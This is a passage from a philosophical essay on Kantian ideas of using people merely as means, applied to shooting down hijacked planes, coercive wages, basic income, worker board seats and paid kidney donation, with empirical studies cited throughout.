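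These votes are only a rough sign of what the public thinks. People who ring a television station are not a random sample, and they learn much more about the hijacker's plans from the play than a real minister would be likely to know. They can also vote only on whether Koch is guilty. German criminal law distinguishes between whether an act was unlawful and whether the person who did it deserves blame, so a viewer could believe that Koch had no right to fire but should not spend his life in prison for it. Such a viewer could acquit Koch and still reject section 14(3), since the court left open how the criminal law should treat someone who gives or carries out such an order.

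The court's ban could not guarantee that the government would never shoot down a hijacked plane. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that in an emergency he would order the air force to do so despite the judgment. But he could not have cited a statute in his defence, and his pilots could have refused, because German military law does not require soldiers to obey an order that violates human dignity.

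German courts had already dealt with a comparable case. In 2002 a senior Frankfurt police officer had a subordinate threaten a kidnapper with pain to make him reveal where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy, who was already dead. A court convicted the officer in 2004 but gave him only a suspended fine. The court could consider his reasons without giving other officers permission to do the same. A court could treat a real Koch in much the same way. A statute like section 14(3) would give ministers permission in advance, when they might have far less evidence than Koch did.

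## The hired worker and the wage

Tax offices and draft boards can use people without asking them, but an employer needs the worker to agree. Kant's *Natural Right Course Lecture Notes by Feyerabend* (2016), a student's record of lectures from 1784, gives the example of a mason whom I use as a means to a house and who uses me as a means to money. Kant remarks a little later that a hired servant "must also will it".

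Between these remarks Kant mentions a goose in Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* who thinks that people serve her because they bring her food, though they plan to eat her. The goose gets something in return, as the mason does, so that can't be what distinguishes them. The difference is that the mason agreed to the arrangement.

As Kleingeld notes, Kant also held that servants may end the contract, though the employer may direct their work while it lasts. But this right does little for a woman who would go hungry if she left. Much of the philosophical dispute over wages is about whether her agreement still counts.

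### Respect and mutual use

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that we expect our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence. Smith compared customers with beggars, and with a spaniel that fawns on its master at dinner. A customer doesn't have to fawn, because she tells the butcher what he will get out of the sale and lets him decide. In *Defending Kant's Classical Liberalism*, Mark White describes buying coffee in similar terms. He uses his baristas to get coffee and they use him to earn a living, but he is polite to them and pays the price on the menu. He thinks people use others merely as means mainly by coercing or deceiving them, and he does neither to his baristas.

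In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Karl Marx wrote that each party to an exchange serves the other only to serve himself. They recognise each other as free and equal owners, and each knows that the other benefits, but neither acts for their common benefit. In *Capital* (1867), Marx follows the buyer and seller of labour from the market into the workplace. The employer now walks in front, and the worker trails behind like someone who has sold his own hide and can expect only a tanning.

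White's point about good manners does not answer Marx, since two people can be charming to each other while each cares only about what he gets. The philosopher G. A. Cohen extended this complaint to markets in general. In a market, he thought, I serve you only so that you will serve me, while a socialist also values serving you and the fact that we serve each other. Maguire (2025), in *Exchange and solidarity*, doubts that traders have to be so selfish. He accepts an argument by the economists Robert Sugden and Luigino Bruni that traders can see a sale as something they do together for the benefit of both, and ask what "we" should do. But he thinks this still falls short of caring about someone, because a person who cares about your needs wants to meet them for their own sake.

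Kant's standard of right does not require traders to aim at each other's good, and ethics probably shouldn't either. It would be nice if the mason hoped I would be happy in my house, but he hardly wrongs me if he is thinking about his wages. Even traders who want to help each other have to settle on a price, and many different prices would benefit them both. If a worker earns £5 an hour for work worth £20 to her employer, they both benefit.

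### Julius's puzzle

Paying someone can look wrong for the same reason that threatening her does. If you offer your neighbour £80 to carry boxes, you give her a reason in order to get her to do it, just as a robber does with his gun. Your offer takes nothing away from her, but that makes no difference under Julius's principle of independence, because her reason still depends on your trying to get her to act. The principle therefore seems to imply that paying any wage is wrong, which is hard to believe.

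Julius answers that exchange, properly understood, upholds independence. He argues that, of the accounts that occur to him, only his own allows people to take part in an exchange while acting, intending and believing with sufficient reason. This is difficult for two reasons. Suppose you intend to pay if your neighbour carries the boxes, and she intends to carry them if you pay. You can both keep these intentions while she stays at home and you keep your money, so they don't explain why either of you starts. And if your only reason to pay is to get the boxes moved, you no longer have a reason once they are in the van, which she could have foreseen.

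According to Maguire, Julius argued that conditional intentions like these cannot explain how each side of an exchange depends on the other. Maguire concludes that an exchange is something two people do together under a social rule, much as two people play chess. On this view, you and your neighbour could each do your part because swapping a morning's work for £80 makes sense for the two of you. You would share that reason equally, and your offer would help her act on it. Exchange would then be a little like deciding together, although your neighbour would still not have to care whether you move.

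Julius thinks some jobs are not exchanges of this kind. When very rich people hire very poor people and draw a substantial surplus from their labour, he argues, they violate independence in the way that coercion does. A worker in that position might understandably not see the arrangement as something she and her employer are doing together. But many well-paid accountants also work only for the money, and it seems wrong to say that their employers are coercing them. The difference must have something to do with the worker's poverty or the employer's surplus, but it is unclear which of them matters and how great it has to be.

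### Work or hunger

Suppose a woman with no savings lives in a valley that has one fruit farm and no public assistance. The grower offers her £5 an hour to pick apples. Her work brings him £20 an hour after all costs except her wage. If she refuses, she will go hungry. She knows all this, and she accepts.

The grower has not deceived or manipulated her, so if her consent is defective, it must be because she is under pressure. On most accounts of the baseline, he has made her an offer rather than a threat, since she was going to be hungry anyway. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) begins with two opposing views of such cases. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson thought that workers without capital have no choice but to sell their labour, and that this lack of choice amounts to coercion. Nozick replied that someone who must work or starve still works voluntarily if everyone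 else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

Zimmerman objects that Nozick's view turns a dispute about freedom into one about justice. He argues that we would first have to decide whether capitalism is just, and by then nobody would care whether it is coercive. He therefore tries to define coercion without relying on moral rights. On his account, a wage offer coerces a worker if she would strongly prefer to have been in a different feasible situation before the offer, and the employer prevents her from being in it.

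He illustrates this with an island that has two factories, both offering terrible jobs. One owner kidnaps a man from the mainland, where he could find much better work, leaves him on the beach, and offers him a job the next day. If the other owner finds him first and makes the same offer, she may be exploiting him, but only the kidnapper coerces him. Similarly, someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and sells it to a sick man at an outrageous price coerces him, while someone who charges the same price after an accident has destroyed everyone else's supply merely exploits him.

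On this account, our grower probably does not coerce the picker if he simply found her hungry, but he does if he bought the other farms in the valley and closed them so that nobody else could hire her. Zimmerman thinks the same distinction matters for the history of capitalism. Early factory workers might have been better off in the countryside. If village life was still viable and factory owners kept them from returning to it, their wages were coercive. He does not try to settle whether this happened.

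Alexander, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers*, replies that on this definition every offer is coercive. Suppose a university pays him $10,000 a week to teach. He would strongly prefer to write cheques on the university's account without teaching, and the university prevents him. Saying that the money belongs to the university would exclude this example, but it would also bring moral rights back into the definition. Alexander concludes that we should argue about who ought to own what rather than about whether wages are coercive.

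In *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman answers that preventing people from taking your things is different from preventing them from managing without you. Suppose the man on the beach starts building a boat out of driftwood that nobody owns, and the second factory owner has her men smash it. She has coerced him, though she would not have if she had only locked him out of her factory. Zimmerman also counts it as coercion when an owner who was about to sell his factory takes it off the market after learning that the buyers are workers who want to run it themselves.

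Smashing the boat is clearly worse than locking a factory, and it makes the job offer look much more like the robber's proposal. But the example works partly because nobody owned the wood. If the factory owner had bought the beach years earlier to build a holiday house, we would need to know whether she was entitled to keep all the driftwood to say whether she was guarding her property or trapping him. Alexander therefore seems right that questions about property remain. Zimmerman himself concedes that circumstances may force someone to take a job even if no particular person forces her.

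Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, offers a way to say what is troubling about such a job without accusing the employer of violating anyone's rights. He thinks we use the word "coercion" both for a serious wrong, such as robbery, and for something bad in a person's life, which is having to serve another person's will instead of her own purposes. The picker probably isn't wronged in the first sense, because the grower may have no duty to hire her on better terms. But she is coerced in the second sense, and that is a reason to prefer an economy in which fewer people have to live like this, if there is one that isn't worse in other ways.

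Garnett distinguishes this from low pay. If the grower paid £19 an hour, the picker would have just as little choice about working for him. Marx thought the same, and wrote in 1844 that forcing wages up would only be "better payment for the slave". If a second grower arrived and also offered £5, the picker might reasonably be more worried about the low pay, but she would no longer be subject to either grower's will, because she could refuse each of them. Garnett accepts that competition between employers makes workers freer in this respect, though he leaves open whether employers as a class might still have power over the picker.

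### What the grower gains from her hunger

In an eight-hour day, the picker makes £160 for the grower and takes home £40. She earns back her wages in two hours and works the other six for him. Marx called this exploitation, and he thought it happened even when employers paid workers the full market value of their capacity to work. Allen Wood, whose doubts about the phrase "merely as a means" we discussed earlier, argued in 1972 that Marx therefore did not consider capitalist exploitation unjust. On Wood's reading, Marx thought that each economic system has its own standards of justice, and that the wage bargain meets those of capitalism.

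Wood's own later account of exploitation is closer to Kant. In a 1995 essay, he held that we exploit people when we use their weakness or need for our own ends, and that doing so fails to respect them even if they agree to it and are better off. This seems to describe the picker well, but it might also describe a dentist, who makes her living from toothache. The difference may be that a dentist who charges everyone the same fee gains nothing extra from a patient's agony, as she would if she doubled the fee when she saw how much pain he was in.

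To apply this test to the grower, suppose he pays students £12 an hour for the same work because they could easily find jobs in town. He pays the picker £7 an hour less only because she is hungry and they are not, so he gains £56 from her hunger over an eight-hour day.

Zimmerman suggests a different measure, by which an exploiter gets much more than the least he would have accepted, while the person he exploits gets hardly more than the least she would have accepted. If the grower would pay up to £20 an hour rather than lose the picker, and she would work for £4 rather than go hungry, then at £5 he gains £15 an hour and she gains £1. If she were even hungrier, she might work for £2. She would then gain £3 from the same £5 wage, so by this measure he would be exploiting her less. Comparing her with the students avoids this odd result.

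The grower can fairly reply that he did not make the picker poor, and that she would complain if he withdrew his offer. His neighbour grows wheat with a machine, hires nobody and does nothing for her. It seems strange to say that the grower wrongs her when he is the only person in the valley who has made her better off.

One answer is that being allowed to do nothing doesn't always mean being allowed to do something slightly better than nothing. Suppose two children are in a burning house. You may stay outside, because going in is dangerous. But if you go in and could carry out both children as easily as one, you must not leave one behind. Similarly, the grower may be free not to hire the picker without being free to hire her on whatever terms she will accept. The comparison isn't perfect, because saving the second child takes no extra effort, while a fair wage would cost the grower money.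 Still, he would make £8 an hour from her work even if he paid her £12, so it is hard to see paying her that as a sacrifice.

The grower's reply is more persuasive as an argument against banning badly paid jobs. A ban does not help the picker if it leaves her with nothing, and whether it would depends on how much her work brings in. Under a minimum wage of £12, the grower would keep her on, because he would lose money by letting her go. But another farmer, who also pays £5 and whose pickers bring him only £6 an hour, would have to dismiss them. He seems much less open to criticism than the grower, since he gains only £1 an hour from each picker.

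### The law around the orchard

The picker is surrounded by apples and would not be hungry if she could eat them, so her hunger is not simply a natural misfortune that the grower came across. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, developed this thought in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). No law orders her to work for the grower, but the law forbids her to eat other people's food or farm their land without permission, and the police will enforce this. If everything in the valley belongs to someone else, she needs somebody's permission to stay alive, and she can get it only by working. Hale concluded that the law of property coerces people into working for factory owners.

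He did not conclude that we should abolish property. He thought that workers also coerce their employers when they threaten to withhold their labour, which they can do because the law does not let employers force them to work. In his view, every wage reflects the bargaining power that the law gives to each side. If so, it is hard to object that a minimum wage introduces force into a free bargain, since the law was already using force when it kept the picker out of the orchard. But if everyone is always coercing everyone else, calling a wage coercive does not tell us whether it is too low.

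The grower could also point out that there would be no apples if he had not planted the trees. Alexander suggests that we can test whether one person prevents another from having something by asking whether the second would have had it if the first did not exist. Without the grower, the picker would have had no orchard, but she might have had the land. This gives her a better claim to a share of the land's value than to the apples, though the claim may be against all landowners and not just him.

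Kant would agree with Hale that property depends on public law, but he drew different conclusions about bargaining. McKean's *Kant, coercion, and the legitimation of inequality* argues that Kant's idea of political freedom misses economic pressure. Kant held that right concerns only the form of people's dealings. When a merchant buys goods from me, whether he will profit from them does not matter to right, and presumably neither does whether the picker is hungry. Kant also wrote that equality before the law is "quite consistent with the greatest inequality" in what people own. As McKean reads him, only coercion violates a person's outward freedom, so the range of choices she has is not a matter of justice.

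McKean gives examples of pressure that this leaves out. In 2017, the chief executives of the 350 largest American firms earned 312 times as much as an average worker, up from 20 times in 1965. Employees may avoid political opinions that would annoy such a powerful boss, even if he never threatens anyone. A woman whose family expects her to look after the children may never seriously consider trying for his job.

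A Kantian has an answer in the picker's case. Kant allowed state poor relief, which Mark White overlooks when he says that Kant would have left the poor to voluntary charity. If Varden is right that a legitimate state must provide this relief, the picker should never have had to choose between the grower and hunger. McKean's criticism is stronger once the state has provided this minimum. A woman who can just about live on public assistance may still accept £7 an hour for work worth £20, and Kant's standard of right hardly covers this. The grower's maxim might be wrong under Kant's ethics, but no one could enforce that judgement. McKean asks why something that shapes people's lives so much should not count as a matter of justice.

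### An income without conditions

One remedy is to make sure that people can afford to refuse work. The American philosopher Karl Widerquist argues for this in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013). He holds that a free person has the power to refuse to work with others. Someone with access to land could refuse by growing her own food, alone or with anyone who wanted to join her. Once other people own all the land, she has to serve at least one of them to survive. She may be able to choose which one, but Widerquist does not think this makes her free. He concludes that the owners owe everyone an income large enough to meet basic needs. They may not make it conditional on work, because that would again force people to serve them.

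If the picker received such an income, she would no longer work for £5, because she could eat without taking the job. She might want £10 to make a day on a ladder worthwhile, and the grower would still gain by paying her that. Widerquist's proposal therefore makes her consent more credible and raises her wage, without anyone having to decide what a fair wage is.

The obvious objection is that people who choose not to work would be living off those who do, arguably using taxpayers much as the grower uses the picker. Widerquist answers that the payment compensates people for the resources that others keep from them, and that any taxpayer may stop working and claim the same income. This is a fair answer so far as the money comes from land and natural resources, but it is less convincing if most of it comes from taxes on wages, as it probably would. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year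 would cost more than $3 trillion before the state recovered any of it in tax.

OpenResearch, an American non-profit, has tested a payment of this size. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Recipients could spend the money as they liked and kept the full payment if they worked.

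In 2024, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported how the payments affected employment. The payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and the time they worked by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than it would otherwise have been. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers asked detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small one.

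These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that people with an unconditional income would stop working, but disappointing for anyone who hoped it would get them better jobs. The trial could not show what would happen if everyone received the money. An orchard that employed one recipient among fifty pickers had no reason to raise its wages, but it might have to if all fifty could afford to leave. The payments also fell slightly short of the official poverty line for a person living alone, and everyone knew they would end after three years, so someone with a steady job would have been unwise to give it up.

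For Widerquist, the main point of the income is that people no longer have to accept whatever work they can get, and an hour or so of extra leisure each week is a modest use of that freedom. The trial can't measure how much the freedom is worth. A recipient who kept the same job at the same wage may still have gained something if she did it knowing that she could quit.

### Seats on the board

Being able to leave gives a worker no say in what her employer does while she stays. Another remedy is codetermination, which gives workers seats on their company's supervisory board. German law has required it in various forms since the early 1950s. The board appoints and oversees the managers and approves major decisions. Workers elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in companies with more than 2,000.

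The shareholders can still outvote the workers. On a board of twelve in a company with more than 2,000 employees, each side has six members, but the shareholders can choose the chairman, who has a second vote if there is a tie. If they vote together, they can win seven to six. On a board where workers have only a third of the seats, the shareholders have a majority without the extra vote.

Companies with more worker representation differ from others in many ways, especially in size, so it is hard to tell what the representatives achieve. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining addressed this problem by studying a change in German law. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of board seats. A reform then exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees, but most existing ones had to keep their worker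 representatives. The economists compared stock corporations founded shortly before and after the reform. To separate the effect of representation from that of a company's age, they also looked at limited liability companies founded at the same times, which the reform did not affect.

The study found that companies with worker representatives had more capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less of their production. Many economists had expected the representatives to discourage investment, because owners would fear that workers would demand the profits. There was no clear effect on profits. But the representatives did not win higher pay for the workers who elected them, or a larger share of what the company earned.

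Studies of other countries suggest that this was not unique to Germany. Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that Norwegian workers earn more in companies with employees on the board, but that this is because such companies tend to be larger and unionised. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) studied a Finnish law that gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees from 1991. The law did not make workers less likely to quit, and at most it slightly improved their pay, health and job security. In interviews and surveys, people said that representation did more to help the two sides share information than to give workers power.

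These results are weak if the aim is to stop employers from underpaying people. In Germany, this may be partly because unions and employers' associations often negotiate wages for a whole industry, which leaves less for a company's board to decide. In any case, a minority of votes gives workers little bargaining power.

Workers might want more from a seat on the board than higher pay. A manager who has to explain a plan to the people who will carry it out must give reasons they might accept, and they can tell him what he has overlooked. That is closer to deciding together than a wage offer is, and it may be why companies with worker representatives invest more. The shareholders can still stop listening at any time, though they would have more reason to listen if the workers could afford to quit.

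Board seats would not help our picker, because her farm is much too small for the law to apply. Even on a farm with 600 workers, she would have only one vote in elections for a third of the board, and a seasonal worker might have gone home before the board next met. She would probably gain more from a union that could stop the harvest. Apples do not keep for long on the tree, so for a few weeks each autumn the grower needs the pickers almost as badly as they need him.

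## The kidney seller and the limits of what may be bought

Kant had no objection to hiring servants, but he thought nobody may sell a part of his own body. Almost every country now bans the sale of kidneys. The US Congress banned payment for organs in 1984, expecting, according to *The worsening transplant organ shortage in USA*, that the dead and some altruistic living donors would supply enough. These donors have not met the need. Hunner (2025), in *Let's end kidney deaths*, puts the American waiting list at more than 100,000 patients and the yearly supply at fewer than 20,000 kidneys from dead donors and fewer than 10,000 from living ones. Most healthy people can manage with one kidney, so enough people have one to spare.

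### How Iran pays for kidneys

Iran is the only country where people may legally sell a kidney. According to *How a compensated kidney donation program facilitates the sale of human organs*, surgeons there transplanted only 112 kidneys between 1967 and 1985, and war with Iraq and foreign sanctions left hospitals short of dialysis equipment. In 1988 the government began a programme that let strangers provide kidneys for payment.

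*Kidneys for Sale* (Moeindarbari and Feizi, 2022) describes how kidney sales work in the Iranian city of Mashhad. A patient without a willing relative registers with a charity, the Kidney Foundation, which usually pairs him with a seller who has the same blood type and compatible tissue. The two agree on a price at or above an official minimum, and the patient pays it through the foundation. The government covers the medical bills, insures the seller for a year and adds 10 million rials, which it calls the gift of altruism. It has never raised this sum, so inflation has cut its value from about $1,200 to $150. Patients therefore bear most of the cost, though the foundation helps poor patients.

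In 436 kidney sales between 2011 and 2018, the average price was about $4,400, less than two years' pay at the minimum wage. The average seller was 30 years old and had eight years of schooling, and about 85 per cent of sellers were men. The buyers were not generally rich either, since 47 per cent were unemployed.

Sellers with more education got slightly more money. Their kidneys are presumably no better, so they were probably less desperate or better at bargaining. In a commentary also titled *Kidneys for Sale*, Ambagtsheer, Columb and colleagues (2022) object to letting the two sides negotiate, because the price then depends on their bargaining skills. In Mashhad, though, eight extra years of schooling raised the price by only about $210, or 5 per cent. Forbidding negotiation may not end it. In Shiraz, where patients may pay only the official rate, buyers and sellers sign an agreement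 that no more money will change hands, and then the buyers secretly pay more.

Moeindarbari and Feizi report that the programme almost eliminated the waiting list within about a decade, although patients still wait some months for a kidney. Payment is no longer the only reason for the shorter list, because parliament approved donations from dead donors in 2000 and they now provide more than half of Iran's transplants. In a review quoted by Roth (2026) in *Iran's kidney market, reviewed in Al-Madina*, Ahmad Faisal and colleagues conclude that the system saves lives but that sellers take part largely out of economic need.

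That need seems to have grown. *İran'da geçim derdi insanları bu noktaya getirdi! Böbreklerini satıyorlar* (2026) reports that in November 2026 people were covering walls in Tehran with adverts for their kidneys, and that one man had turned down 1.5 billion tomans because it would not clear his debts.

### What becomes of the sellers

The best-known study of sellers comes from Chennai in India, where the trade continued after a ban in 1994. Madhav Goyal and colleagues (2002) interviewed 305 people who had sold a kidney there, on average six years earlier. They had received $1,070 on average, though brokers and clinics had promised about a third more. Of the sellers, 96 per cent had sold a kidney to pay off debts, but three-quarters were still in debt when interviewed. Their families' incomes had fallen by a third since the sale. When asked about their health, 86 per cent said it had got worse,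 and 79 per cent would not recommend selling a kidney.

The researchers relied on people's memories and had no comparison group of equally indebted people who had kept both kidneys. But someone who sells a kidney at one of the worst points in his life should, on average, be doing somewhat better six years later. These families' incomes fell instead, which suggests that the operation itself did harm, perhaps because labourers could no longer do heavy work.

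Later research on illegal markets is no more encouraging. Anwar Naqvi and colleagues (2007) interviewed 239 sellers in Pakistan, of whom 88 per cent saw no improvement in their finances and 98 per cent reported worse health.

Iran's legal sellers may do better, but the evidence is thin. *A fair exchange* cites a study of 60 Iranian donors, of whom 78 per cent were satisfied and 22 per cent had regrets. But *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* cites reports that 60 per cent of paid Iranian donors were in bad health afterwards. Both could be true, since a seller can be in worse health and still think the money was worth it. Legality probably makes it easier for sellers to report harm. Ambagtsheer and colleagues point out that black-market sellers are reluctant to do so because they risk conviction themselves.

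Good care also makes the operation much safer. In the United States, Abimereki Muzaale and colleagues (2014) found that about 31 in 10,000 donors developed kidney failure within 15 years, compared with 4 in 10,000 similar people who were healthy enough to donate but hadn't. Donating multiplies the risk, but the risk remains small for people who have passed strict health checks.

Almost any moral theory condemns what happened in Chennai, where poor people sold a kidney for less than the buyers had promised and ended up poorer. A seller without these problems is a better test of what is wrong with the sale itself. Suppose a 40-year-old teacher with no debts reads the medical research and decides to sell a kidney to the state for $50,000. The state will look after her health for life and give the kidney to whoever needs it most. She plans to spend the money on a year of travel.

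### Kant and the tooth

Kant's objection starts from his distinction between things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, and things with dignity, which nothing can replace. He says that skill and diligence have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have a "fancy price" because people enjoy them without needing them. Keeping promises and helping others on principle have dignity, and so do persons, because they are capable of morality.

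But a kidney isn't a person, and a transplant can replace it with another healthy, compatible kidney, so it seems to have a price by Kant's own definition. Kant needs a further claim about the teacher's body to get from her dignity to a ban on selling her kidney. He says that a person can be his own master but not his own owner, and so may not dispose of himself as he pleases.

Kant applies this to teeth in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. In his day, dentists transplanted healthy teeth from poor people into the mouths of the rich. Kant calls giving away or selling a tooth for transplant a way of "partially murdering oneself", and he says the same of a man who has himself castrated to make an easier living as a singer. He allows a patient to have a diseased limb removed to save his life. He also allows people to cut their hair, because hair is not an organ, but says that cutting it to sell is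 "not altogether free from blame".

Read literally, Kant condemns giving away a tooth as much as selling one. A woman who gives her brother a kidney would then be partially murdering herself, which is very hard to believe. A Kantian could say that Kant was really worried about people losing parts they need in order to act. Most donors function well with one kidney, so on this reading they would do nothing wrong by giving one away, nor would the teacher by selling hers.

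Kant finds some fault even with selling hair, which grows back, so money seems to matter too, though he does not explain why. He may have been thinking about motives, since he also says that people debase humanity in themselves when they use themselves merely as a means to a "discretionary end". Saving a brother's life is not discretionary in the way a year of travel is. But this reading would excuse a father who sells a kidney to pay for his daughter's operation, while condemning a donor who takes no money and only wants to be in the newspaper. It also does not explain why Kant condemns giving away a tooth, which might be a kindness.

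The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see how people who violate Kant's duties to themselves are using themselves merely as means. The teacher has actually consented to everything that will happen to her. The view that Kant objected to the loss of a needed part seems the most defensible, since it explains why a tooth is different from hair. But it gives us hardly any reason to object to payment.

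### A right to do what one should not

Even if the teacher ought not to sell, it doesn't follow that anyone may stop her. Taylor (2004), in *A Kantian Defense of Self-Ownership*, argues that Kant's principles support a limited form of self-ownership, in which others have a duty not to interfere physically with a person's body. Taylor thinks this is compatible with duties to oneself. For example, I may have a right to kill myself, in that you must not interfere, and still have a duty to go on living. Taylor admits that Kant, who called suicide a crime, would probably not have accepted this example.

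Taylor also derives a right to transfer what one owns from the right to keep others away from it. The owner stops using the thing and stops excluding the buyer, promises not to resume either, and goes on excluding everyone else. This account works for a table but is harder to apply to a kidney. If the teacher changes her mind on the morning of the operation, a court could make her return the money, but it surely must not order surgeons to take the kidney. She can therefore sell it only in the sense that she may accept money for a donation she can call off until the anaesthetic takes effect.

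Taylor also argues against forcing people for their own good. If everyone did this, he says, people would lose their self-control, which they develop only by exercising it, and without it nobody could act effectively, even to help others. This is a rather weak argument against a ban on kidney sales, because people would still have plenty of other decisions to practise on. A stronger argument is that the teacher understands the risks and that the state lets people take greater risks for pay, as soldiers do.

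Kerstein is less friendly to kidney markets. In a 2009 article, *Autonomy, Moral Constraints, and Markets in Kidneys*, he rejects the philosopher James Stacey Taylor's claim that anyone who values autonomy for its own sake should favour such markets. He argues that under current conditions even a regulated market would sometimes break two Kantian constraints, one against expressing disrespect for the dignity of humanity and the other against using people merely as means. This could happen in a country where only the poor sell and the rich come to think of them as a supply of organs. But Kerstein says only "sometimes", so the teacher's sale may break neither constraint, since nobody is deceiving or pressuring her and her kidney may go to someone poorer than she is.

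### Spoiled goods and desperate sellers

Some philosophers object to selling certain things even if the seller is financially comfortable and the price is fair. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that different goods should be valued in different ways. According to Santori's *The Market in the Kingdom of Ends* (2024), Anderson contrasts use, the proper way to value a commodity, with higher attitudes such as respect. Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), argues that a kidney market encourages people to see one another as collections of spare parts. He thinks this problem is separate from the sellers' poverty, so his objection applies to the teacher too.

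Friendship is the clearest example of a good that money spoils, because a man who pays someone to be his friend does not get a friend. But a kidney that a patient bought cleans his blood as well as one he was given. If the sale spoils anything, it must be people's attitudes, though the teacher may have a healthy respect for her body.

Santori agrees that some irreplaceable goods should not be for sale, but denies that Kant thought trade in general was morally inferior. On his reading, people in a morally good market pursue their own aims while helping others pursue theirs. The teacher could be doing this, since she may want to travel and also be glad that a stranger can stop dialysis.

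Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski go much further in *Markets without Limits*. They argue that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money, so they would let the teacher sell a kidney. They think the meaning of payment is mostly a matter of convention, like what people wear to funerals, and that a society should change its conventions if they cause thousands of deaths.

Blackmail looks like a counterexample to Brennan and Jaworski's principle. Red may keep quiet about Gold's affair for free, but he may not charge her for his silence. Brennan and Jaworski could follow White and answer that Red must not let money influence his judgement about whether to tell her spouse. If so, he was never free to keep quiet for any reason he liked. But the teacher is free to keep her kidney for any reason or none, so it is less clear why money should be an improper reason to give it up.

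The American philosopher Debra Satz focuses more on the people who trade than on what they sell. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she objects to markets in which people are badly informed or desperate, and to markets that harm people severely or undermine their standing as equals. Chennai's market had almost all of these faults. None of her objections rules out the teacher's sale considered by itself.

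But Satz also considers how a market affects people who would rather not take part in it. Once kidneys have a price, a moneylender can treat a borrower's kidney as security for a loan. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen reported that lenders near Chennai became more aggressive in places where many people had sold kidneys. A poor woman who wants to keep both of hers may therefore be worse off when her neighbours are allowed to sell theirs. This is the best argument for restricting the teacher's freedom, though a restriction milder than a ban, such as turning away sellers who are in debt, might be enough.

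Moeindarbari and Feizi respond to the worry that sellers are desperate by saying that the market did not make them poor. They add that selling a kidney is such a great sacrifice that it reliably shows who is poor, so the government could help them. This is a strange recommendation, since a government can identify poor people before they sell a kidney. The foundation in Mashhad does better when it first tries to solve a would-be seller's money problems. Moeindarbari and Feizi report that this help, along with medical warnings and legal obstacles, deters most applicants.

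### Blood, mice and other motives

Sandel's worry about attitudes is partly a prediction, and researchers have tested similar ones. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British sociologist Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. He argued that payment made the blood supply less safe, because poor sellers had reason to hide illnesses such as hepatitis, and that it discouraged people from donating for free, an effect economists call crowding out. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that he could not see why the chance to sell blood should make anyone less willing to give it.

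Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) tested this on 262 Swedish students. They invited some to take the health check for new blood donors without payment, offered others about $7, and let a third group choose between taking the $7 and giving it to charity. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent agreed for money, and 53 per cent agreed when they could give the money away. The offers had no significant effect on men.

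Rewards usually increase donations at real blood drives. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) had the American Red Cross advertise gift cards worth $5 to $15 at randomly chosen drives in Ohio. More people came, and cards worth more attracted more of them, although some had switched from nearby drives. In 2013 the same economists reviewed field studies of 19 rewards and found that 18 had increased donations. Claudia Niza and colleagues pooled a smaller set of studies that year and found no clear effect either way. Titmuss was probably right that payment puts some people off, but there is little sign that it generally reduces the supply. His worry about infected blood is also less pressing now that laboratories can test for hepatitis.

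A kidney is a much bigger thing to give, and *Kidneys for Sale* (Jackson, Haugen and Segev, 2022) points out that most research on paying for one has only asked people what they would do. Moeindarbari and Feizi think their data confirm crowding out, because very few people in Mashhad gave a kidney for nothing. But relatives have less reason to give when the patient can buy from a stranger. This is not always a loss, because women in some families come under heavy pressure to donate, and a market makes it easier for them to refuse.

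Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) tested whether markets make people care less about harming others. Each of their participants in Bonn was responsible for a healthy young mouse that a laboratory would otherwise have killed as surplus. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent let the experimenters gas the mouse in return for €10. Others were sellers who bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. With one buyer and one seller, 72 per cent of the sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, and in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 per cent were.

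Falk and Szech suggested that traders share their guilt with a partner, see others trading and become absorbed in the bargaining. But people in the markets had ten rounds to trade, while those who decided alone chose only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) found that repeating the decision, rather than trading itself, seemed to explain the difference.

In 2023 Christoph Huber and colleagues published a much larger test of a related idea, that competition makes people behave less morally. They asked research teams around the world to design experiments and ran 45 of them online with about 18,000 participants. On average, competition worsened behaviour by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked at random one participant who had competed and one who had not, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100. The results also varied widely between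 designs, so a single striking experiment, such as the one with the mice, is weak evidence about markets in general.

We can't learn much about the teacher from any of this, because Falk and Szech's participants accepted a few euros to let a mouse be killed, whereas her sale would probably save a person's life.

### An American tax credit

The *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create something fairly close to her case. It would give anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger a refundable tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, so a donor who owes less than $10,000 in tax would get the difference in cash. If the donor died before the five years ended, her final tax return would include the rest of the $50,000. The credit would cover kidneys removed from 2027 through 2036.

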